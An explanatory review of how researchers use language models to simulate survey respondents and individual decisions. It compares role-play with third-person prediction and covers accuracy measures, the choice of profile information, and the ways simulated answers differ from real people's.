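# Simulating individual human decisions with language models: role-play, third-person prediction and the checks they need

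## What it means to simulate a respondent with a language model

A simulated respondent is a set of answers that a large language model produces in place of a described person's answers. A researcher writes the description, adds a survey question or an experimental scenario, and records the model's answer as though a participant had given it. Repeating this for many descriptions produces a table laid out like survey data, which researchers often call a silicon sample. A simulated respondent based on extensive data about one real person, such as hundreds of earlier answers or a long interview, is usually called a digital twin.

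Much of the appeal of simulating respondents is the low price. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (Venkat, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a free platform that gives ordinary online questionnaires to digital twins. The simulations cost about 1.1 cents per respondent, even though each twin's description contained a real person's answers to 500 questions.

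Social scientists mostly use simulations to prepare for studies with people. Stanford's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* lists testing assumptions, running pilot studies and estimating how many participants a study will need. Market researchers use simulations to screen product ideas and question wordings. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, mention a method that the firm PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive to predict how people would rank new personal-care products. They also note that Esomar, an industry body, has issued guidance for buyers of synthetic data. The polling company YouGov (2026) promotes its own digital twins to businesses. Political campaigns are a newer market. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed researchers about focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters.

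These users need different things. A company choosing between two advertisements needs to know which one works better, a pollster needs a percentage, and another firm may need to know what one particular customer will do. A simulation can be good at one of these and bad at the others, or bad at all of them. Simulations often fail tests against real people. For example, Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reported for the Pew Research Center that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

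### From a profile to an answer

The model has only its training and the prompt to draw on. The prompt has four parts, though researchers do not always separate them cleanly.

The profile is the information about the person in the prompt. It may be a line of demographics, a list of earlier survey answers, an interview transcript or a record of past choices. After the profile, the prompt gives the question or, in an experiment, the stimulus, which is the news article, price or message whose effect the researcher wants to measure. An instruction specifies how the model should use both, and an answer format specifies what it should return, typically the number of one of the listed options, so that a program can read the reply.

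A survey designed for a screen has to be carefully converted to text before a language model can answer it. A slider becomes a sentence giving the labels at each end and the permitted range. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the software has to collect those answers before sending the later questions in a separate request. On the platform that Venkat and colleagues built, 99.6% of 197,000 requested answers were filled in and within the permitted range on the first attempt. This is evidence that models can complete a questionnaire, but not that their answers resemble those of real people.

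Researchers also have to decide how many questions to send the model at once. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reviewed 75 preprints and found that 66 sent one question or a small block at a time, starting afresh after each, while 17 sent the whole questionnaire in a single request (eight did both). Separate requests stop one answer from influencing the next. Real respondents' earlier answers can influence their later ones, so the single request is arguably the closer imitation of a survey, and it costs much less.

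Finally, most simulations sample the model's answers repeatedly. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the software draws from them, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer. Lam and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and ran each profile 30 times, producing 60,360 simulated respondents from 2,012 real survey participants in Singapore.

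Those 30 runs are closer to one respondent answering 30 times than to 30 people who fit the description. Two people with the same profile often disagree, for reasons that the profile leaves out. Suchecki and Florès measured how much a model's answers vary when it responds repeatedly from the same profile, and found that this variation was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that the profile could not explain.

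### Answering as the person, or judging from outside

The instruction can put the model in either of two positions, and the choice between them is the task framing. In first-person role-play the researcher tells the model to be the person and takes its reply as the person's own answer. An invented example, with all the parts in place:

> You are a 46-year-old nurse. You live in a suburb, have two children and drive to work. Your city is considering a daily charge for driving into the centre. Do you support the charge? Reply with "yes" or "no" only.

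In third-person prediction the model stays outside and estimates what the person would answer:

> A 46-year-old nurse lives in a suburb, has two children and drives to work. Her city is considering a daily charge for driving into the centre. A survey asks whether she supports the charge. Which answer is she most likely to give? Reply with "yes" or "no" only.

When the model must pick from fixed labels, as it must in the example above, researchers also call the task classification. A further way of judging from outside is comparative judgement, which replaces the single verdict with a choice between two people or two options:

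> Person A is a 46-year-old nurse who drives to work from a suburb. Person B is a 29-year-old designer who cycles to work in the centre. Which of them is more likely to support a daily charge for driving into the centre? Reply with "A" or "B" only.

Changing the framing alone can change the results, even though the profile and the question stay nearly the same, so a report of a simulation should give the exact wording of the prompt. Some published prompts are not purely role-play or purely third-person prediction, but the one Lam and colleagues used is plain role-play. It sets a scene in which a researcher visits the respondent's home in 2020, continues with "You are a [AGE] year-old [GENDER]" and a dozen further attributes, and ends with "Give your answer according to this persona."

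Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, present a prompt that mixes role-play with third-person prediction. It begins "You are simulating a survey respondent", which sounds like role-play, but the task is then to predict "how this person would answer a specific survey question". The part containing the profile switches back to "You are a survey respondent" and "What is your answer to the following question", but ends with a request for "the most likely answer for this respondent". The model must return a short explanation based on the profile, followed by the number of the chosen option.

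The study tested which attributes to put in a profile and used the same mixed prompt throughout, so its results cannot show whether role-play or prediction works better. Nothing suggests that the mixture was a mistake. The phrase "most likely answer" also matters for another reason, which the later arithmetic explains.

### Two early studies

Two papers from 2023 gave the field much of its vocabulary. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) proposed that economists use language models the way they use *homo economicus*, the idealised rational agent of their theories. The economist gives the agent some preferences and information, puts it in a situation, and sees what it does. Horton called the simulated agent *homo silicus* and tried it in four situations with GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model.

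Horton's opening experiment used dictator games, in which one player decides how much money each of two players gets. In one game, the chooser could take 600 and leave the other player 400, or take 300 and leave 700. When Horton added a sentence such as "You only care about fairness between players" to the prompt, the most capable version of GPT-3 chose the more equal division in every game except one, where equality meant that both players got nothing. It also mostly followed instructions to care only about the total or only about its own payoff. The less capable versions made almost the same choice whatever the instruction, so the method depended on the quality of the model.

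The other three experiments were about judgements and decisions:

- In a well-known survey, 82% of people had called it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Horton varied the new price and the politics of the respondent. Simulated moderates and libertarians accepted $20, and no simulated respondent accepted $40.
- One hundred simulated respondents divided a safety budget between cars and highways. Whichever division the prompt presented as the existing policy became the most popular choice, which reproduces the human preference for the status quo.
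- A simulated employer chose between two applicants for a dishwashing job. A minimum wage of $15 raised the average wage of the person hired by $1.83 and shifted hiring towards the applicant with experience, in line with what Horton had found in a field experiment with real employers.

In these comparisons, Horton checked whether an effect appeared and which way it pointed, and did not claim that the percentages would carry over to people. GPT-3's training data may have included accounts of the original experiments. When Horton asked it to report the published results of the dictator games, it got them wrong, giving 59% for a figure that was really 31%. This is some reassurance, though a model could get the percentages wrong and still have learned the general finding. Horton recommended using simulations to pilot experiments cheaply, then confirming the results with people.

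In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) came from political science and were interested in populations. They turned the recorded characteristics of each real participant in American surveys into a short first-person backstory and had GPT-3 continue the text. The term "silicon sample" comes from this work. They argued that a language model contains the views of many groups, and that a suitable backstory can draw out the views of one of them.

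In the best-known test in *Out of One, Many*, GPT-3 simulated how each participant voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The simulated vote matched the participant's own in 85% to 89% of cases, with much weaker results for independents. Higher individual agreement did not mean a more accurate overall vote share. In 2012, individual agreement was at its lowest, but the simulated Republican share was 39.1%, close to the participants' 40.4%. In 2020, agreement was at its highest, but the simulated share was 47.2%, six points above the participants' 41.2%. Another study in the paper examined how answers to different questions are related, but did not evaluate whether any individual's answers were right.

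### One person, one group, one effect

Simulations can have at least three kinds of target: one person's answer, a group's distribution (the share of the group that gives each answer), or a treatment effect. A treatment effect is the difference in average answers between people randomly assigned to see one thing and people randomly assigned to see another.

A simulation can reproduce the distribution of a group's answers and still predict individual answers poorly. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people say yes to a question and 40 say no. A simulation that ignores their profiles and draws each answer at random, with a 60% chance of yes, will match this distribution apart from sampling noise. But it will match a person's own answer only 52% of the time on average, because the two agree only when both are yes (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or both are no (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

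Another simulation answers yes for everyone. It predicts 60% of the individuals correctly, more than the random draws do, but its distribution is useless because it shows a divided group as unanimous. Anyone who chose between the two simulations by counting correct answers would still pick this one.

A simulation needs information about the individuals to do well on both counts. Suppose it uses their profiles to correctly identify 50 of the 60 people who say yes and 30 of the 40 who say no. It is right about 80 people, and because it also wrongly predicts yes for 10 people, its total of yes answers is again 60.

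| Simulation | Simulated share of yes | Individuals matched | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws at 60/40 | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| Yes for everyone | 100% | 60% | 0 |
| Informative profiles | 60% | 80% | 0.58 |

A simulation's accuracy on treatment effects can differ from its accuracy on percentages or individuals. Suppose a message raises support among people from 60% to 70%, and a simulation predicts 80% and 90%. Both predictions are 20 points too high, but the estimated effect of 10 points is correct because the errors cancel in the subtraction. A simulation that predicts "yes" for everyone would match 60% of individuals before the message and 70% after it, so it would appear to improve even though it showed no effect.

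A prompt that requests a person's "most likely answer" is literally a request for the choice with the best chance of being correct for that individual. If the profiles are weak, that choice is nearly always the majority answer. Fröhling and colleagues request the most likely answer for each person but score only the resulting group distribution. Predicting individuals and matching the group distribution are different aims, though they need not conflict much when the profiles are informative.

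### The basic measures

Individual-level accuracy is the share of simulated answers that match the answer of the person described. Computing it requires a profile of a real person who has also answered the question. A profile of an invented person can contribute to a group estimate, but there is no real person's answer to compare with the simulated one.

Accuracy means little without a comparison. The majority baseline is the accuracy that one reaches by giving everyone the most common answer, 60% in the example. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, builds a comparison into the number itself. It subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each side uses each answer, and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

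κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both uninformed simulations in the table score 0, since 52% and 60% are what chance produces in each case. Fröhling and colleagues cite work by Hwang, Majumder and Tandon in which people with the same basic demographics agreed with one another at a kappa of around 0.5, so a demographic profile leaves much about a person unknown.

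Distributional match is how close the distribution of simulated answers is to the distribution of human answers in a group. One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If 60% of a group answers yes and 40% answers no, random draws in those proportions would score about 0, and predicting yes for everyone would score about 0.49. For answers on a numerical scale, researchers often also compare averages and standard deviations. The standard deviations help because a group of moderates and a group split between extremes can have the same average.

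The remaining measure, the test–retest ceiling, is how well participants reproduce their own answers when asked again. If someone's answers are inconsistent over two weeks, a simulation has no stable answers to match.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report all of these reference points for one set of questions in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the November 2026 version, they simulated 1,052 American adults with Claude Opus 5.5 and scored the answers on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. Random guessing would have been right 35% of the time, and the majority baseline was 59.3%. Simulations reached 60.4% with a demographic profile and 72.8% with a profile that included an interview and other survey answers. When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched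 their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

The 60.4% achieved with the demographic profile is about one percentage point above the baseline, so the profile added almost nothing to a guess that treats everybody alike. The richer profile closed about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

The baseline of guessing the most common answer requires human answers, which are not always available. An older survey can sometimes supply them. Park and colleagues could take the most common answer from the 2022 public survey for 132 questions, and that guess was right 56.3% of the time.

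"Ceiling" is slightly misleading, too, because a simulation can beat the retest just by giving a person's most common answer. If someone would say yes on 80% of occasions, two of their answers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulation that always says yes matches 80% of them. The retest figure is best treated as a benchmark for how stable the answers are.

In real data, simulated answers match the typical answer for a person's profile better than they match that person's own answer, much as the arithmetic would suggest. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 simulated respondents from the attributes of European Social Survey participants in 28 countries, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. They used the human data to estimate the expected answer for each profile. The simulated answers correlated with this expected answer at 0.59 for Google's Gemini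 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. The participants' own answers correlated with it at 0.44, so the models' answers were more typical of each profile than those of the people who had it. The simulated answers correlated with the participants' own answers at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

In the Singapore study, Lam and colleagues found a similar gap on a different measure. The simulated averages were about 0.4 standard deviations from the human ones, which they judge moderately faithful, but only around 40% of the simulated answers were the same as the matched person's.

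The best-known result on treatment effects is more favourable. In a Stanford study, GPT-4 simulated a representative sample of Americans, and the simulated effects of 476 experimental treatments correlated at 0.85 with the effects measured in people. This is encouraging for users who want to rank messages, but those who need the size of an effect should be more careful, because doubling every simulated effect would leave the correlation unchanged.

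## Choosing what to tell the model about the person

Richer profiles made Park and colleagues' simulations more accurate, but few projects can afford a long interview with every respondent, and extra information sometimes makes a simulation worse. Types of profile differ in cost, how much they improve accuracy and the errors they introduce.

### Demographics

A demographic profile is easy to build because census tables and public surveys supply the figures. A researcher can even invent the people. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) used a program to generate respondents with four attributes each. The program drew each attribute separately, so the totals for each attribute roughly matched the population, but the combinations of attributes might not. If a program draws age and education this way, 80-year-olds will be as likely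 to have degrees as 30-year-olds.

Evidence on how much demographic details help is mixed. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) cites some studies in which models given demographic profiles approximated group opinions and others in which they failed, especially for minorities and non-Western populations. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested 18 models against a large American election survey and found that they were weak at simulating subgroups, even though firms often sell synthetic respondents as a way to study subgroups.

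Giving the model a person's demographics can even be worse than giving it no profile. The survey platform Prolific questioned 996 Americans about politics and consumer matters, then tried to reproduce the results with simulations. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating each person from their demographics led to roughly three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the model once for the overall distribution, with no information about the respondents. The simulated people converged on stereotyped answers. The method that was worst at reproducing the distribution was also among the best at identifying the most popular answer, so checking only the most popular answers would have hidden the error.

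### Earlier survey answers

Survey answers are expensive to collect from scratch, but long-running panels already hold thousands of them. A panel's terms of use may, however, restrict which models a researcher can use. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) used a European survey of people over 50. The survey's terms keep the data off cloud services, so they ran Qwen3 14B, a small open model, on their own machines.

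One study simulated 5,461 participants from France, Germany and Spain twice, once from seven demographic facts and once from a profile that also included their remaining survey answers, about 175 items in total. Each simulation predicted answers to 15 questions about retirement, health, work and well-being. Total variation distance is the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the human one. It averaged 42% with demographics alone and 28% with the survey answers added. The richer profile gave a closer match on 12 of the 15 questions.

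One question was how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. With demographic profiles, the model gave the correct answer, €2,420, almost every time. Many real participants got it wrong or did not know. With survey answers, the model made some human mistakes, such as forgetting the interest on the first year's interest, but still far fewer than the participants did.

The gains for individuals were uneven. Participants' answers about how likely they were to be working full-time after 63 correlated at only 0.08 with the demographic simulation and at 0.28 with the richer one. A random forest, a standard statistical method that learns from other people's answers to the same question, reached 0.44. The comparison favors the random forest because the language model had no such training, but a researcher who already has those answers may not need a language model.

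Garzón and colleagues also tried to reproduce a study of 270 working Americans. In that study, financial knowledge, attention to the future and tolerance of risk each predicted retirement saving, and the three interacted, so the effect of one depended on the levels of the others. Demographic profiles reproduced the three separate effects quite closely but not the interaction. Profiles with hundreds of survey answers reproduced the three-way interaction at about half its original size (−0.09 against −0.19). However, they also reversed the sign of a two-way interaction, added one that the original study had not found, and failed to reproduce the separate effect of risk tolerance. The researchers count this test in favour of the richer profiles, but the two kinds of profile seem to have done about equally well.

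*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) added information in steps, which makes the effect of each step easier to see. The study built profiles from answers that members of a Dutch household panel gave before 2023, then predicted the same people's later answers. Full histories are long, so some profiles contained a summary written by GPT-5.4, and others added the earlier answers most relevant to each new question. A program retrieved these answers either by shared words or by similarity of meaning. The table gives the results for 500 people with GPT-5.4 on the panel's core questions, which cover subjects such as health, work and politics. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance introduced earlier, and lower is better.

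| Information about the person | Answers matching the person's own | Divergence from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background variables | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus answers retrieved by shared words | 52.9% | 0.315 |
| The same, plus answers retrieved by meaning | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The distribution improved a great deal, but the match with individuals rose by only about five points in total. Even that gain may be overstated, because the sampling favoured people with many answers on record. Jia and colleagues also sorted the real and the simulated respondents into clusters of people who answer alike. The two sets of clusters agreed barely better than chance in nearly every setting, which gives market researchers reason to be cautious about finding customer segments this way.

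Background variables improved the distribution of answers in this study, whereas demographics made it worse in Prolific's. Differences between the baselines probably explain much of this. Jia's team put each question to the model 500 times without a profile, and a model tends to give the same answer repeatedly, so almost any profile would add some needed variety. Prolific asked for the whole distribution at once, so the model's response could reflect divided opinion. This baseline is harder to beat, and it takes one request instead of hundreds.

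Researchers must also decide how to present a person's answers to the model. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave the model 65 items about each of 522 Koreans in their thirties, either as a plain list or as a biographical story. The items covered demographics, family background, and knowledge and experience of the arts. The participants had also said whether they would attend a concert and an exhibition, first at the regular price and then at a price of their own choosing, and how much they would pay.

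With a basic prompt, GPT-4o got every answer right for 4.0% of participants when it had the list and 0.2% when it had the story. These are small counts, 21 people and one. When predicting whether people would attend at their own price, the model was only one or two points more accurate with the list (70.5% against 69.2% for the concert, 76.4% against 74.5% for the exhibition). There is no sign that a story helps, and it takes extra work to write. Asking the model to reason step by step, or retrieving only the relevant items, did not consistently help either.

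### Interview transcripts

An interview can bring out things that the writers of a questionnaire didn't think to ask about, but it is slow. In the 2024 version of Park's study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People*, each participant talked to an AI interviewer for two hours before completing the surveys and experiments. For 1,052 people, that is more than 2,100 hours of interviews.

In this study's best-known result, the simulations predicted participants' answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks before (*Position*, 2025). Choi and colleagues cite this as 85% accuracy, but it is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' test–retest consistency, not the share of answers predicted correctly. On the 2026 figures given earlier, guessing the most common answer for everyone would score about 75% on this scale (59.3 divided by 79.5).

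Interviews may also be unnecessary where good survey data exist. Fröhling and colleagues note that Park's team found structured survey answers worked about as well. Information that helps predict individuals may not be enough to predict a distribution. Research Live reports that in Prolific's study, adding the transcripts halved the loss of variation among the simulated people, but the single request with no profile still did better. Asking for a probability for each option, instead of one forced answer per person, cut the error by 35% to 48%. No method was as accurate as a second sample of people.

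### Past choices

A person's earlier decisions can be the most informative profile, provided the new decision is of the same kind. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) used a survey of 561 people in the UK about home heating. In each of three experiments, participants chose six times among three options, such as a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump, whose costs and other features changed each time. The model had to predict the sixth choice. The table gives the average accuracy over the three experiments. Random guessing would score 33%.

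| Information added to a basic description of the home | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 37% | 42% |
| Demographics | 47% | 39% | 41% |
| Statements of values and attitudes | 43% | 32% | 31% |
| The first five choices | 77% | 50% | 48% |
| First five choices and demographics | 75% | 51% | 42% |
| All of these | 72% | 47% | 38% |

Demographics added almost nothing to accuracy, and statements about the environment and lifestyle made every model less accurate. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the test, reached 77% with the earlier choices alone and scored five percentage points lower when the prompt included everything. A mixed logit model, the usual statistical tool for such data, scored 60%. A tougher comparison would be to predict, without any model, the option the person picked most often in the first five rounds.

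Including attitudes in the profile probably made the predictions worse because it pushed the models towards respectable answers. All the models chose gas boilers and unrenovated homes too rarely, whatever the profile contained. DeepSeek-R1 came much closer to the real distribution of choices when the prompt included the person's earlier choices, though the difference was still statistically significant.

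Five choices in a survey are easy to collect because the participant is already there, but records of real behaviour, such as shopping histories, raise privacy concerns. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) released its code but withheld the individual records and the profiles linked to them because they could help identify people. Past choices are also most useful for predicting similar ones. Five decisions about boilers are a good guide to a sixth but may be a poor guide to the same person's vote.

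### Over-determination

With all these profiles, a language model responds as if a few of the listed traits determined the answer, and adding more detail does not fix this. Suchecki and Florès call the problem over-determination. It makes simulated people who share a profile too similar and exaggerates the differences between groups with different profiles.

They measured the two separately. Each profile listed a European's country, nine facts about the person's circumstances and 21 statements of personal values. They used the same regression to predict answers from these traits, once for the real participants and once for each of the two models. The regression splits the variation in answers into the part the profile accounts for and the remainder, which is roughly how much people with the same profile disagree. In the table, 1 is the total variation among the real participants.

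| | Real participants | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounted for by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The profile produced about three times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, while the variation it didn't explain was less than a third of people's. Gemini's total variation was 0.872, against 1 for people, so a researcher who compared only the totals might conclude that its respondents were nearly as varied as real ones. On some questions the differences between profiles were very large. On whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, the profile alone produced more variation in each model's answers (1.22) than there was among all the real participants. This fits Pew's finding that synthetic respondents exaggerate the gaps between demographic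 groups.

Models do not always exaggerate the differences between groups. In GPT-5-mini's simulation, 89% of respondents said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of real people, which left little room for groups to differ.

The researchers also measured how much each trait contributed to predicting the answers. Personal values accounted for about 37% of what the profile could predict in people's answers, but 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. The models gave most weight to the trait closest in meaning to the question. When the question was whether government should reduce income differences, a belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14% of people's. The best predictor of people's answers was the country they lived in, which has no obvious connection with the wording of the question.

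Removing the favoured traits did not restore human variety. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential traits for each question from GPT-5-mini, the variation due to the profile fell by about half, and the model relied on a few of the remaining traits. When only the most influential trait was missing, the second most influential replaced it on 13 of the 15 questions. The models' answers to different questions were also more closely related than people's. On a scale from 1 (all answers move together) to 15 (answers to the 15 questions are unrelated), people scored 9.7 and the models about 5.

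Even if half of the variation in people's answers were noise, the profile would account for only about 38% of the rest, compared with around 70% of the variation in the models' own answers, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The layout of the prompt is a more serious limitation. The values always came last, directly before the question, so their weight in the models' answers may partly be an effect of position. The prompt also told the model to role-play "a consumer", which is an odd way to introduce questions about religion and immigration.

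Richer profiles make simulated people within a demographic group less alike because their descriptions differ. In the retirement study, the similarity in reported saving among simulated people of the same age group and gender fell by about two thirds when survey answers replaced bare demographics. But the simulated answers were still too predictable. Knowledge, attention to the future and risk tolerance explained 85% of the variation in saving among simulated participants with rich profiles, compared with 59% among the real participants of the original study. Suchecki and Florès also cite a set of 19 preregistered studies in which digital twins' answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of the real people, despite extensive data on each person.

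### A rule for choosing the profile

Because a model relies heavily on whatever the profile contains, the choice of traits matters more than their number. Fröhling and colleagues compared six ways of picking five traits for each question, using four surveys from the United States and Germany. The simplest way worked best, which was to take the five survey items most strongly correlated with the target question in human data. It beat picking the items with the most similar wording and asking the language model to choose the most useful ones. The models' selections were also unstable. The largest Llama model named the same item as most important in just under 60% of repeated runs, and the smallest models did so in about 15%.

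Irrelevant details about a person can make a model perform much worse. Fröhling and colleagues cite experiments by Luz de Araujo and others in which adding facts such as a name or a favourite colour lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. Those experiments used tasks with correct answers, so the size of the loss may be different for opinion surveys.

Profiles also helped more on some questions than on others. In the same comparison, simulated distributions were closer to the human ones on divisive questions than on nearly unanimous ones. Jia and colleagues, however, found the highest accuracy on questions with little disagreement. Both results can hold because the majority answer to a nearly unanimous question is right for almost everyone, and a profile can only push some simulated people away from it.

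The evidence supports choosing what to tell the model according to what it has to predict. For a group's distribution, the first step should be to ask the model for the distribution directly. Simulating individuals is worthwhile only if their profiles bring the result closer to human data. For individual answers, the starting point should be past choices of the same kind, or a few earlier answers that correlate with the target among real people. More information should be added only while it keeps improving accuracy on people whose data were not used to select it; a 2026 reliability study found that richer profiles help with diminishing returns. An interview is worth doing mainly when no suitable answers exist or when the later questions are not yet known.

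The rule should exclude items that repeat the question in other words, because the item that correlates best with a question is often one of these. If the profile includes the answer, or a near copy of it, the test measures copying. When Choi and colleagues put participants' real replies to earlier questions into the conversation, in place of the model's own, Qwen's accuracy on the exact price people would pay for the concert rose from 10% to 34%. Some of that gain comes from earlier replies that nearly imply the later answer. For example, a person who will pay the regular price would almost certainly also come if they could choose the price.

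Before predicting answers to a separate survey on financial literacy, Garzón and colleagues removed ten arithmetic items from the profiles, including the one about compound interest. In their main test they removed only the target question and left related ones in, so those results may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. As a neater safeguard, the Dutch study predicted answers to the panel's regular questionnaires from one-off surveys and vice versa, so last year's answer to the same question was never in the profile.

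A researcher should therefore remove the target question, any rewording of it and any item whose answer nearly determines the target answer, and then check that everything left would be available in real use. If last year's answer to the same question will be available, it can stay in the profile, but the simulation then has to be more accurate than copying that answer.

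## Asking the model to answer as the person

In first-person role-play, the researcher gives the model the profile and from then on treats it much like a participant.

### Running a role-play

The role instruction is often a single sentence. Every prompt in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) begins "You are a resident of Baltimore answering a local survey". The person's profile and 2025 survey answers come next, followed by the new questions and an instruction to give short answers with no explanation.

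The researcher then addresses the model as "you" and presents the question or stimulus in the words a human participant would read. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) gave models the demographics of real consumers, showed them an image of a new product idea and asked, "How likely are you to purchase the product?"

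When a chat model plays a participant, the researcher's questions fill the user's turns and the participant's answers fill the assistant's turns. The model can therefore continue a conversation that a real person began. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had people chat with a bot about a subject such as music before making a decision. They then gave the model the same conversation, with the person's recorded replies in the assistant's turns, and left it to supply only the decision.

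The researcher can send the questions separately, all at once, or one after another in the same conversation, where the model sees its earlier answers. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods with 10.8 million simulated answers. Ten models simulated 7,530 Americans, who had rated how warmly they felt towards 16 social groups on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. The distance is how far, on average, the simulated ratings in a subgroup would have to move for their distribution to match the human one.

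| How the model answered | Average error per person | Distance from the human distribution | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 17.9 | 14.7 | 3 h 22 min |
| One after another | 18.2 | 14.2 | 9 h 29 min |
| All in one reply | 17.7 | 13.6 | 1 h 35 min |

Having the model answer all the questions in one reply was the cheapest method to run and gave answer distributions closest to those of real people, but it barely changed the accuracy for individuals. The smallest Gemma model did best when each question was asked separately, so the choice between the two methods needs to be checked for each model.

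Asking each question separately has another weakness. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) points out that simulated questionnaires can look accurate when each question is scored on its own but still mislead anyone who groups respondents by their answers to several questions.

Finally, the researcher gets an answer from the model by reading the probabilities it assigns to the options, forcing it to pick one, asking it to state a probability for each, or letting it write freely and classifying the text afterwards. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested eight such methods with 32 million simulated answers about politics. Forcing a choice predicted individuals best on most of the surveys, and asking for stated probabilities best matched the distribution of answers in groups. Reading the probabilities directly gave unstable answers. When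 the researchers relabelled the options or reversed their order, the larger models' answers agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.27, compared with 0.74 for forced choices. The prompts told the model that it was a political scientist predicting responses, so these results may not carry over exactly to role-play.

The order of the options affects the model's answers whichever method the researcher uses. In earlier work by Kreutner's group, one small Llama model chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last in the list. Shuffling the options for each simulated respondent is an easy precaution.

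### What role-play offers

Role-play is attractive mainly because it follows the same procedure as a study with people. The researcher can keep the questionnaire's wording, show the simulated treatment and control groups the same materials that people saw, and analyse the results with the same code. The researcher also doesn't have to decide in advance which information the model should use.

Role-play also produces reasons. When Maier and colleagues asked simulated consumers about their purchase intentions, the replies included specific objections, such as a product seeming too high-end for the person's budget. The real participants' comments were often as short as "It's good". The researchers count the richer replies as an advantage. The replies are useful as a list of possible objections, but they don't show how many customers have them, and people who write "It's good" may not have a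 detailed reason. A researcher who wants to rely on the reasons should test them separately from the ratings. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) does this for sunscreen by comparing the simulated reasons with reasons coded from people's own comments.

Finally, a role-playing model can take part in a task with many rounds, where each decision depends on what happened before. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had models act as sellers in 60 rounds of a second-price auction. In such an auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or the seller's reserve price if that is higher. If nobody bids as much as the reserve price, the seller keeps the item and earns nothing. For each of three models, the researchers created 40 sellers with the demographics of real participants. In each round, the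 seller set a reserve price between 0 and 100 and then learned the profit.

### The pull of the model's default

In the auction, all three models set lower and less varied prices than people did. The table compares people with GPT-4o, the model that differed most from them.

| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 76% |
| GPT-4o with a demographic profile | 16.1 | 11.7 | 94% |
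| The same, told to seek risk | 81.6 | 15.0 | 8% |
| The same, shown part of a person's record | 27.1 | 21.9 | 76% |

As a seller, GPT-4o was cautious by default and nearly always made a sale. Telling it to seek risk made its pricing absurd, and raising the temperature did not make its prices noticeably more human either. Showing the model some of a real person's rounds and having it continue did make them more human, though they still varied less from round to round than people's prices. When Feng and colleagues shuffled those earlier rounds, the result hardly changed, so the model was probably copying the spread of prices it had seen rather than the way the person learned from them.

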